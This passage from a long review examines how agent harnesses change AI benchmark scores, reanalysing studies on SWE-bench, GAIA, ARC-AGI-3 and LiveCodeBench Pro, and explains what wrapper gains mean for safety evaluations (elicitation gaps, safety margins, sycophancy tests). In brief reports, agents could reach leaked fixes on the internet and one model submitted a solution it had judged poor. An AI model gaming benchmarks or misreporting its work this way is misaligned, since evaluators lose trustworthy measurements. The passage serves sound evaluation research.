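In all nine combinations, the two runs also scored oddly close to each other, within one point. Gaps of about three points would have been common on 100 tasks if as many tasks had changed outcome as in the reruns by Liu and Han. It would be worth repeating the grid before anyone relies on the exact ratio.

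Still, every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, and there are plausible reasons in the transcripts. Under the minimal harness, the model often found a reasonable fix but then used up its 50 steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something that had worked. This is decent evidence that adding the safeguards helps a harness that has none.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found larger gaps between SWE-agent and HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. In its results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

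Chance can't easily explain differences of 17 tasks or more out of 50 (34 percentage points). But Epoch AI found a difference of at most 11 points between wrappers for GPT-5 on the full benchmark. One of the wrappers compared here was made for fixing code, while the other, HAL Generalist, was made for tasks of any kind and was probably a poor fit for this work. The scores alone don't show whether the models failed to fix the bugs or failed to deliver their fixes in a usable form.

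### Starace's 28 points

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered hypotheses and then tested three harnesses with five models on 139 GAIA questions, three times each. In the ReAct harness, a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater harness divides the work among three roles, and the rater can send an answer back. The planner-executor harness writes a complete plan before using any tools.

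The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of the two levels, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model on the easier level, and the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 23 to 25 points.

The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault cut short. Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's programming library couldn't read, which ended 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs but none of its ReAct runs. Counting those 43 runs as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. If they had succeeded as often as the ReAct runs, the gap would be about 23 points. Excluding them may inflate the structured harnesses' scores, since the fault seems to have occurred after long searches, which are more common on hard questions.

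A more serious problem is that the harnesses had different tools. ReAct kept a web browser that it had to operate step by step, while the other two had web search and a text editor. ReAct made 22 tool calls per question on the harder level, compared with nine and six for the others, and some of those calls may simply reflect clumsier browsing. Starace acknowledges that only the comparison between the other two harnesses isolates the structure of the agent. On the harder level, without the faulty runs, the gaps in points were:

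| Model | Largest gap among all three | Planner-actor-rater minus planner-executor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 | +26.2 | +16.8 to +35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | +3.5 | −4.3 to +11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.9 | +1.3 | −3.5 to +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | −10.9 | −18.6 to −3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | −4.3 | −8.9 to +0.8 |

When the harnesses have equal tools, the gap between their scores almost disappears for Opus but not for Haiku. Gemini scored about 11 points higher with the harness with which Haiku scored lowest. The structure of the harness clearly mattered for Haiku and Gemini, in opposite directions.

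The middle column has its own bias, because the highest of three noisy scores minus the lowest is positive even when the harnesses are equally good. An interval around that difference will therefore almost never include zero. For GPT-5.5, every direct comparison between two harnesses is compatible with no difference.

Starace also departed from the registered plan by turning reasoning off for all five models, because the cost of reasoning was unpredictable. This keeps the comparison fair but makes it less like ordinary use. A separate planning step could plausibly help a model more when it can't reason privately first.

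### The case for small effects

Arjmandi compared model makers' own harnesses with a neutral one, LangChain's Deep Agents. The tasks came from four private codebases and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in Deep Agents. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Deep Agents, with an interval of −4.4 to +6.9.

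These intervals are consistent with differences of several points either way, and Arjmandi doesn't claim that the harnesses are equivalent. The choice of tasks also affects the averages. In a preliminary run, Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its maker's harness, got different results on 24 of the 256 tasks, and all 24 went into the final set of 80. A harness could most easily make a difference on borderline tasks like these, so including them all probably made an effect easier to find.

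The average for Opus combines two larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks from real codebases and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems. Randomly shuffling the "codebase" and "contest" labels produced a contrast this large only 0.3% of the time. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, so the pattern for Opus is a hypothesis to test in the next study.

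Which harness scored higher with Opus depends on how the grader treats runs that time out. The neutral harness reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, and Anthropic's reached it in one. The grader tested whatever repair existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 passed. An earlier plan was to count timeouts as failures, which would have put Anthropic's harness ahead by almost 6 points.

Liu and Han have the strongest evidence of small wrapper effects, because they tested a grid of seven models and three production harnesses and included reruns. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same model and harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Averaged over four models on the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to +1.2.

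They also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. With two of the models, they found 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in each of two runs. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in the other seven, which is about what coin tosses would produce.

Qwen3.8-27B was an exception, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set. In 34 of the OpenCode runs, the model's response reached a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, whereas Claude Code did. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was another exception, scoring 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, over two runs. Testing only one of these models would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about OpenCode's effect on the other.

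In the study by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3's scores in the three harnesses differed by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap has a p-value of 0.03, which is unremarkable when researchers test nine pairs.

### Why the studies disagree

The quality of the worse harness explains a good part of the conflict. The largest gaps involve a harness that lacked common safeguards, didn't suit the task or couldn't deliver its output, as with OpenClaw's minimal adapter. Comparisons between finished products mostly show small gaps.

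*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and coding tasks, running each task once per model and harness and giving partial credit for unfinished work. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 7.0 points. Leaving out Goose and Nanobot, the two harnesses with the lowest overall scores, lowers the median to about 3.8. Gaps tend to shrink when fewer harnesses are compared, but this drop is larger than one would expect from that alone. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 25.9 in Goose and between 58 and 65 in the five harnesses other than Goose and Nanobot.

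A mature wrapper doesn't guarantee a good result, as Inkling in Pi and Qwen in OpenCode show. A wrapper's effect also depends on the conditions it runs under. Lewis found a large gain with a very small context window, but the gain disappeared when the window was large.

Near-saturated tasks are a weaker explanation for the small differences between harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% to 98% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, so no harness could have added more than about 4 points, and Kimi's gain of 1.7 points removed 11 of its 26 failures. But GLM had more room to improve on the benchmark's 51 hardest tasks, and it still solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness. The models that Liu and Han tested solved between 22% and 84% of the hard tasks, so saturation can't account for the small average differences in their results.

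Selective reporting probably inflates the published gains, because people seldom write about a redesign that had no effect. All eight harness changes that Zhang and colleagues list from other sources are improvements. At least one of those gains, AHE's, didn't reappear when other researchers tried a weaker version of the system on held-out tasks.

Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on one group of tasks and measured the result on others. Compared with using one shared harness for all models, this barely changed the average score (by at most 0.14 points) and modestly raised the share of tasks with full credit (by 2.5 to 2.7 points). The gaps in the original table had looked much larger.

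Small samples can produce large gaps by luck, which people then notice and publish. They also leave estimates too uncertain to rule out moderate effects. Arjmandi's Opus result, for example, is compatible with either harness being 7 points better. Most of the other evidence for small effects comes from task sets several times as large, so sample size alone can't explain why the studies disagree.

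Vendor tuning looks like a weak explanation for now. If makers trained their models to suit their own harnesses, those pairings should win consistently. In *Harness-Bench*, OpenAI's Codex ranked sixth, sixth and fifth of seven with the company's three models on the general tasks. It ranked first with two of them on tasks with images and other media, but there were only 26 of those tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, Liu and Han measured a lead of about 2 points for Claude Code, which wasn't significant after correction. They also cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. Strong tuning can therefore cause large gaps, but these tests of commercial pairings haven't shown one.

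### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Starace registered and then rejected the prediction that stronger models would need less help from their harness because they would plan, check and recover without prompting. On GAIA's easier level, the gap did shrink as capability rose, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

Starace offers two possible explanations. A poor harness may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard enough to need it. Or the strong models may have been close to their maximum scores on the easy questions, which left little room for a gap.

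The results may have another explanation, because ReAct had different tools. With equal tools, the gaps were 26, 4 and 1 points on the harder level, and 25, 0.5 and 3 on the easier level. That is roughly the pattern Starace had predicted, at least within Anthropic's models. By contrast, ReAct's disadvantage didn't shrink. Gemini is a counterexample, since it was among the most capable models in the study and still had an 11-point gap with equal tools.

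*Harness-Bench* also found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models. Part of that correlation comes from how the two measures are calculated, because a single very bad harness both lowers a model's average and increases its spread. Ranking the models by their score with their best harness instead weakens the correlation to about −0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only ten models. That ranking is imperfect too, because a wide spread tends to raise a model's best score.

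The result also depends on what counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and a small spread, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit varied by 9 points between harnesses. For both GLM models, that share varied by 13.5 points.

How much a wrapper appears to help also depends on the unit of measurement. In Imbue's experiment with revision loops, the strongest model gained the fewest points but had the largest share of its failures removed.

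The gap between competent harnesses probably narrows for stronger models on familiar kinds of coding work. Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every run with every harness that Liu and Han tried. But a harness can still make a large difference on other tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra gained 36 to 80 points from a harness that preserved its context between turns.

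## Reporting a gain and checking someone else's claim

Many announcements of a wrapper's gain consist of two percentages with an arrow between them. To credit the wrapper, a reader needs to know how the builder got each percentage and what else could explain the difference. An invented example shows that a sufficient report can be short:

> A team ran Model X at high effort on 200 tasks from repositories it hadn't used while developing its wrapper. The model solved 112 tasks in the plain harness and 131 with the wrapper. It solved 31 tasks only with the wrapper and 12 only without it, so the gain is 9.5 points, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 15.8. Both setups had one attempt per task, no network access and a one-hour limit, and timeouts counted as failures. The average cost per task was $0.90 in the plain harness and $2.10 with the wrapper. The plain model solved 121 tasks when it had two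 attempts at each and the same tests to choose between them, at a cost of $1.85 per task. The team had compared 40 versions of the wrapper on 60 tasks from other repositories, for about $5,000, and ran only the last version on these 200. It has published the code, the result for every task and the transcripts.

The 121 may be the most useful number here. The wrapper leads by 19 tasks, but by only ten when the plain model gets a similar budget, so about half of the gain comes from the larger budget. Readers can recompute the interval from the counts of 31 and 12.

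The tuning history is easy to leave out, because the finished wrapper doesn't show it. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* reports that the company's coding agent scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the model Kimi K3. The run cost $49.80, compared with $552 for Claude Fable 5. A team of agents led by GPT-5.6 Sol had first spent 17 hours improving Cline. To judge the improvement, a reader needs Kimi K3's score with the earlier version of Cline, the tasks the agents practised on, and the price of those 17 hours, which the $49.80 doesn't include.

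Run records matter because they show which prompts were refused and which model answered the rest, which can't be determined from a score alone. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 was automatic in Claude Code, but *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* explains that the API refused flagged prompts unless the tester had enabled a fallback. Two testers could therefore both report a score for "Claude Fable 5" when one score includes Opus 4.8's answers and the other includes refusals.

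### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent submission to a benchmark include a *Harness Card*, a form with seven headings. They filled one in for the full harness in their own experiment:

| Heading | What the submitter discloses | Example: the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, limits on time and steps | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
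| Tool | The tools, their descriptions, the format of errors | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, ordering, compression, retrieval, memory, caching | 32,000 tokens, older steps summarised, five retrieved passages |
| Scheduling | The agent loop and the rules for stopping, retrying and delegating | Three tries with growing delays, rollback to earlier states |
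| Observability | Logs, transcripts, whether others can audit failures | Full traces, ten saved states |
| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests, final check of the patch | Self-checks, output validation, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | Permissions, side effects, secrets, human approval | A list of allowed tools |

Two of these headings would have helped with problems described earlier. Under Context, ARC Prize would have had to state that its first ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning. Under Execution, testers on SWE-Bench Pro would have had to state that agents could reach the internet, where the fixes were available.

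But the card describes only the harness that ran, with no field for earlier versions, cost or uncertainty. Two builders could file identical cards even if one wrote the harness in an afternoon and the other picked it from 200 versions tested on the graded tasks. Zhang and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and list as an open question whether disclosure can deal with people who choose a harness to get the result they want.

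The card also leaves out the model's settings, which the paper gives in a separate table. The researchers used each provider's defaults, with at most 4,096 tokens of output per call. A reader who wants to know the reasoning effort would have to look up each provider's default from spring 2026.

The paper reports costs, which the card doesn't require, and they affect how to interpret its results. Across the three models, the full harness cost $78.27 and the minimal one $71.02. For GPT-5.4, the full harness added 8.5 points and cut the bill by a third, from $34.19 to $23.05, so extra spending can't explain the gain. For GLM-5.1, it added 13 points but raised the bill by 71%, so a cost-matched baseline might achieve some of that gain too.

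Complete disclosure doesn't show which setting mattered, either. The minimal and full harnesses differ in about twenty listed settings, including the context limit, the wording of errors and the treatment of empty patches. Zhang and colleagues suggest switching one heading's settings at a time in future experiments. They also propose three measurements from the transcripts:

- *Recovery rate* is the share of errors after which the agent is making progress again within a given number of steps.
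- *Context retention* is the share of the relevant files, tests and constraints that are still in the context at each step.
- *Control lag* is the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving a correction.

If a wrapper is supposed to raise the score by improving memory, context retention should rise too. The researchers didn't calculate any of the three measures for their own grid, so nobody yet knows how well these measures explain gains in practice.

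### Reading leaderboard labels

Terminal-Bench labels each entry with an agent and a model. This is better than listing the model alone because readers can see when two entries share a model but differ in harness. But the label can omit a difference in reasoning effort, as the earlier "Opus" example showed, and it doesn't show how much the agent was tuned.

ARC Prize separates entries by who ran the test. For its Verified board, its own staff run the system on the semi-private tasks. Under its testing policy, a commercial model qualifies only if its API brings in more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that paying customers on that scale push a company to make its model useful in general and give it less reason to fit the model to one benchmark.

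A wrapper from a small team normally starts on the Community board, where submissions get a light review and builders report most of the scores themselves. ARC Prize verifies only exceptional entries. For verification, the team must publish the whole solution as open source and supply a notebook that starts with one click and finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 of the costs for a new high score. "Verified" means that an outsider has run the system once on hidden tasks, so a second run might give a different score.

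ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists each entry's authors, benchmark version, task set, score, cost and date. The ARC-AGI-3 entries are all labeled "Public Demo", so readers shouldn't mistake them for semi-private results. But the table has no column for the base model or for a baseline. A harness called DreamTeam scored 38.1% for $18,000 in May, and one called baseline1 scored 99.0% for $400 in July. The improvement may come from better harness design or from newer models, and readers can't tell which from the table.

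Under its policy, ARC Prize asks people who test on public data without submitting anything to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize hasn't verified the result.

### NVIDIA's 100% on ARC-AGI-3

On 21 August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent AVO had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5. According to the announcement's subtitle, the project "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%".

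AVO stands for Agentic Variation Operators. NVIDIA built it to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. In one seven-day run, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and committed 40 versions of a kernel. Two parts of the system keep such long runs going:

- The persistent memory stores earlier versions, test results, measurements and accumulated reasoning outside the model's context. When one context ends, the agent continues from this record and doesn't have to reconstruct the search.
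- The supervisor watches the run as a whole. If progress stalls or the agent keeps repeating an unproductive cycle, the supervisor can redirect it to another strategy. The main agent still decides what to inspect, change and test.

The engineers connected AVO to the ARC-AGI-3 games and gave it each frame as text, without images, along with a list of the available actions. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions.

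NVIDIA itself gives good reasons not to read the result as a 70-point gain. ARC Prize measured the 30% at High effort, while AVO ran at a different reasoning setting and in a very different evaluation setup. NVIDIA writes that the two numbers shouldn't count as "a direct measurement of the performance contribution of AVO". It adds that the 100% is a public-set result. The 30% comes from the semi-private games. The company later reworded the post to separate the task sets more clearly, but it kept the comparison in the subtitle.

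ARC Prize had also published part of a better baseline. It ran Opus 5 on the public games at High effort and reported which ones the model completed, including five that no model had beaten before. To measure what AVO adds, NVIDIA could have run Opus 5 on those 25 games at AVO's reasoning setting, with Anthropic's own context features turned on. GPT-6 Astra's results under ARC Prize's two official harnesses suggest that such features alone could account for much of the gap.

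The closest comparison in the post is with VISTA, the harness for visual games whose interface design NVIDIA partly followed. With the same model, VISTA completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions, and AVO used 12% fewer. NVIDIA suggests that AVO's memory may have helped by reducing repeated exploration, but the systems also differ in how they show the grid and manage context, and no experiment isolates the memory's effect. The post gives neither the cost nor the number of complete runs, and without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether 12% is more than the usual variation between runs.

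VISTA's result also means that AVO's particular memory and supervisor aren't necessary for finishing the public games. A perfect score wasn't new either, since the Community board lists a harness called Tycho at 100.0% for $2,986, dated 29 July.

The obvious next experiment would be to run four versions of AVO on the public games: complete, without memory, without the supervisor, and without either. Since the complete system already scores 100%, the score might not distinguish the versions, and the number of actions would be a more sensitive measure. It would also be useful to count the supervisor's interventions, because if it never intervened during these games, it can't have contributed.

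The announcement supports a narrower claim. AVO with Opus 5 plays the public games very well, and an agent built for kernel work reached that level after NVIDIA gave it a new interface. That is decent evidence that the design is general, although the interface was partly based on a system made for these games.

A day later, Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) passed on a headline from the technology site The New Stack that gave the model 30% alone and 100% inside AVO, without the caveats. Four Signals is a news digest in which an AI persona rates stories for engineering managers, and it gave this one 9 for technical depth. The headline closely follows NVIDIA's subtitle, and might have said that AVO completed every public game if the subtitle had.

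### Strands' 99.95%

A week after NVIDIA's post, the digest listed a similar story, Four Signals' *How a Strands agent took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 99.95%* (2026), which called the result a breakthrough in agent reasoning. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building agents, and its developers had used it to play ARC-AGI-3.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a program called the runner writes the current grid to one file and adds it to a log of the whole game in another. The model can search the log and write scripts to test its ideas. It then saves a list of actions to a third file. The runner checks the list, plays the moves and records what happened. When the list runs out, the cycle starts again. If the model doesn't write the file, the harness prompts it to do so.

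The published code creates a new agent for each round of planning, so continuity between rounds seems to come from the files. OpenAI's settings instead keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Over the 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts.

The developers compare their 99.95% with the official 30.16% and conclude that a lot of intelligence goes unused without a harness. The comparison has the same faults as NVIDIA's, and the developers give fewer warnings about them. They don't say that they used the public set, but the count of 25 games shows that they did, since the semi-private set has 55. They also don't state the reasoning effort, the number of runs or the cost. The function printed in the post records token use but always returns a cost of 0.0.

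Two other statements in the post need correcting. It describes the harness as the same minimal one developers use in production, which is fair for the toolkit, but the runner and its action format are specific to this benchmark. It also says that GPT-6 Astra needed a custom harness for its near-perfect score, but ARC Prize had used context features that OpenAI offers to every developer.

The developers credit the design with a huge improvement in token efficiency. Their figure of 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses comes from PRO-LONG, the research behind the method, not from the Strands run.

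Still, Strands has one important advantage over NVIDIA, as its developers point out, because they published the code. Anyone willing to pay for the calls can run the missing baseline, repeat the result and test the system without the log or the scripts. If a submission meets the remaining conditions, ARC Prize could also choose to test it on the hidden games.

### Seven problems on LiveCodeBench Pro

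Poetiq, the startup behind the ARC-AGI-2 revision loop, has reported gains on LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of programming-contest problems. With its harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 78.6% to 90.9% and GPT-5.5 from 89.6% to 93.9%. This claim is better than the previous two in one respect. Poetiq tuned the harness on one model and found that it helped others without changing it, so the harness does more than patch one model's weaknesses.

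The percentages in the published table allow a rough reconstruction of the counts. GPT-5.5's scores fit 147 and 154 correct answers out of 164 problems, which makes the gain seven problems. (A total of 163 would fit these two percentages as well, and the gain would still be seven.)

Whether seven problems could be luck depends on how many the model lost when it used the harness. Plain GPT-5.5 failed 17 problems, so the harness can have rescued at most 17, and in that case it must have lost ten. The exact paired test gives these two-sided p-values:

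| Solved only with the harness | Solved only without it | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 17 | 10 | 0.25 |

The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if the harness failed on no more than one problem that the model solved without it. It would be a little surprising if the harness gained seven problems and lost none, since even two runs of the same setup usually each solve some problems that the other misses. Poetiq could settle the question by publishing the pass or fail result for each problem with and without the harness.

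Gemini's gain is much harder to attribute to luck. On 164 problems, it would be a net gain of about 20. The plain model failed about 35, so at most the wrapper fixed all 35 and broke 15 others. That is the most even split possible, and its p-value is still only 0.007. This assumes that Poetiq ran the model once with the wrapper and once without it, on the same problems.

The table gives some reason to doubt that assumption. No whole number of correct answers out of 164 rounds to 78.6%, since 129 rounds to 78.7%. Nor does any other total from 160 to 167 problems allow 78.6%. The figure could be an average of several runs or come from a slightly different set of problems. If somebody else measured it, the two Gemini scores aren't a paired comparison.

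The hard category has a similar issue. Its percentages appear to come from 12 problems in some rows and 13 in others. The difference hardly affects the overall score, but seven correct answers are 58% of 12 and 54% of 13, so the harness could seem to gain or lose four points in this category without any change in what it solved.

The scores also don't show how much the extra answers cost. Contest problems usually come with sample inputs and outputs, so a retry baseline is easy to build. It would need a net gain of seven problems to match Poetiq's result with GPT-5.5. A reader should look for the number of calls and the cost per problem in both arms of the comparison, and ask for a retry baseline run at the same budget.

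A harness that also raises other models' scores may still be fitted to the benchmark's problems, as AHE's results showed. If Poetiq tuned its harness on some of these 164 problems, the scores on the rest would be the better evidence.

The harness very probably improves Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on this kind of problem, if the baseline is comparable. The GPT-5.5 gain is plausible, but seven problems without task-by-task results aren't enough to establish it.

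### A checklist for someone else's claim

- Find the two runs behind the gain. If the same tester didn't make both, treat the difference as a rough guide.
- Check that both arms used the same model version, reasoning effort, task set, time limits and rule for failures.
- Convert the percentages to numbers of tasks, and look for how many tasks each arm solved that the other didn't.
- Look for the number of complete runs, and whether the score is their average or the best of them.
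- Compare the cost of the two arms, and ask what the plain model scores on the wrapper's budget.
- Find out how many versions the builder tried, and on which tasks.
- Check whether the agent could reach the answers, and whether anyone read the transcripts of its successes.
- If the builder credits one component, look for a run without it.
- Prefer claims with public code and task-by-task results, and rerun a few tasks if the decision is expensive.

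## What wrapper gains mean for safety evaluations

A company choosing a coding agent loses fairly little if a weak harness makes a good model look mediocre. The same mistake is more serious when the test checks whether a model can break into a well-defended network, because a low score is then a reason to release the model. A failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed with that harness and budget. Cheating and chance aside, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

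Safety testers also have to allow for wrappers that nobody has built yet. A lab may test a model for a few weeks, and its customers may then spend years building tools around it. The lab can restrict or withdraw a commercial model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test measured and what a more skilled or better-funded user could get from the same model. Suppose a lab plans to add safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model scores 45%. If better wrappers have added up to 20 points on similar tests, the lab can't rule out that users will reach 65%.

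The lab can put more work into its own harness and report how much it did, so that outsiders can judge how much further a better one could raise the score. It can add the safeguards at a score of 40% instead of 60%, which leaves a *safety margin* of 20 points. It can also repeat the tests when wrappers improve.

Retries widen the gap, since an attacker may need only one success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Its pass@1 would be around 50%, but someone who could retry freely and recognise a success would solve about two thirds. An attacker can't always retry freely, though, because a failed break-in may alert the defender.

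### One model at 33% and 62%

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares a simple harness with the best public one. The simple harness gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use it.

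They then forecast scores for January 2026 at both levels of effort, predicting 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high. The top published score in early 2026 was about 81%, although leaked solutions may have raised it. Anyone who had planned around the lower forecast would have underestimated the top score by about 27 points.

For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less effort into Cybench. A small gap between existing harnesses can therefore mean that people have put little effort into improving them, so it is a poor reason for choosing a small safety margin.

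The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only partly a gap in general ability. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the best harnesses often have knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests.

### Wrapper gains in units of training compute

An earlier study tried to put such gains on a common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the *compute-equivalent gain* as

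C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train a model, and C′ is the computation needed to train an unenhanced model to the score the first model gets with its enhancement. If a model with a calculator scores the same as a model that has no calculator but was trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had gains above 20. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. Using a trained verifier to pick the best of 100 answers had a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark, at 200 times the running cost. Davidson and colleagues took all the results from other papers and had little confidence in any individual estimate. Several of the techniques also involve further training, so they aren't wrappers in the strict sense.

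Expressing a wrapper's gain as an equivalent increase in training compute can make a narrow improvement look general, because extra training helps with most tasks, while a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic. It can also credit an agent's design with a gain that came from extra computation at run time. On HumanEval, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the LATS agent's gain over basic prompting was equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute. Kapoor and colleagues later retested LATS and found that simple retries did about as well.

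The policy argument depends less on the exact numbers than on cost. Many people can afford to improve a frontier model that few organisations could afford to train. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety margin, or "safety buffer".

### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), treats its results as reasonable lower bounds, according to Starace. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others. That is a lot of work for one evaluation, but little compared with what outside developers do after a release. The unequal tuning could distort comparisons between models.

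METR now chooses a harness for each model on a small development set and fixes spurious failures there. It then runs the model on a separate, larger test set, with six attempts per task.

METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own, a ReAct loop and Triframe, which gets advice before each step, generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other model calls rate highest. Readers had doubted that these could compete with commercial products, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead:

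- With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to a coin toss.
- With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. This leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

The products may have had no advantage because people mostly use them interactively, and these runs had no user. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help. In one run, Opus in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A user could have stepped in at either point. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

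This is good evidence that METR wasn't missing an easy gain from a popular product, but it doesn't show that the harnesses drew out the models' best performance. The METR researcher thought that more prompting to keep the models from giving up early might help moderately, and that GPT-5-Codex might do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

A harness that doubles a model's time horizon could change the worst plausible case, even if the effect is small compared with the statistical noise. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Doubling the central estimate gives 5 hours 24 minutes, which is still within the range, but doubling the top of the range gives almost 12 hours.

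For the strongest models, the tasks may now limit measurement more than the harness does. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Tests of how a model behaves

Some safety tests measure a model's tendencies, such as whether it flatters users, rather than its abilities. The lower-bound argument doesn't apply to them, because a wrapper can make behaviour better or worse.

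In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three wrappers, and Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. A ReAct loop and a wrapper with a critic each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. A *map-reduce* wrapper, which splits a question into parts for separate calls and then combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points.

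Most of the tests were multiple-choice, but the map-reduce wrapper's separate calls rarely saw the answer options, which changed the questions. Gringras found that format alone could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points on the same items. With open-ended questions, scores rose by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 on the sycophancy test. Some of the difference may come from the grading, since a program read off the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

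Another wrapper, which showed the whole question to three workers and combined their answers, made almost no difference when Gringras held the format constant. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers passed with the wrapper and 772 without it. With open-ended questions, 837 passed with it and 843 without.

That doesn't fully explain the 7.3 points, because the wrapper in this comparison wasn't map-reduce. Removing the options should also, if anything, have raised the bias and sycophancy scores. But in map-reduce, a final call still had to turn the open-ended pieces into one of the original options, which may have caused some of the loss.

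The effects also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A lab therefore can't assume that a safety score measured without a wrapper will hold for its own model in its product.

These results are consistent with the large gains in capability, because the wrappers had only simple local tools and the benchmarks didn't test long or dangerous tasks. An agent with a shell and several hours to attack a server could benefit far more from its wrapper than a model answering short questions would.

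### What policymakers read about older models

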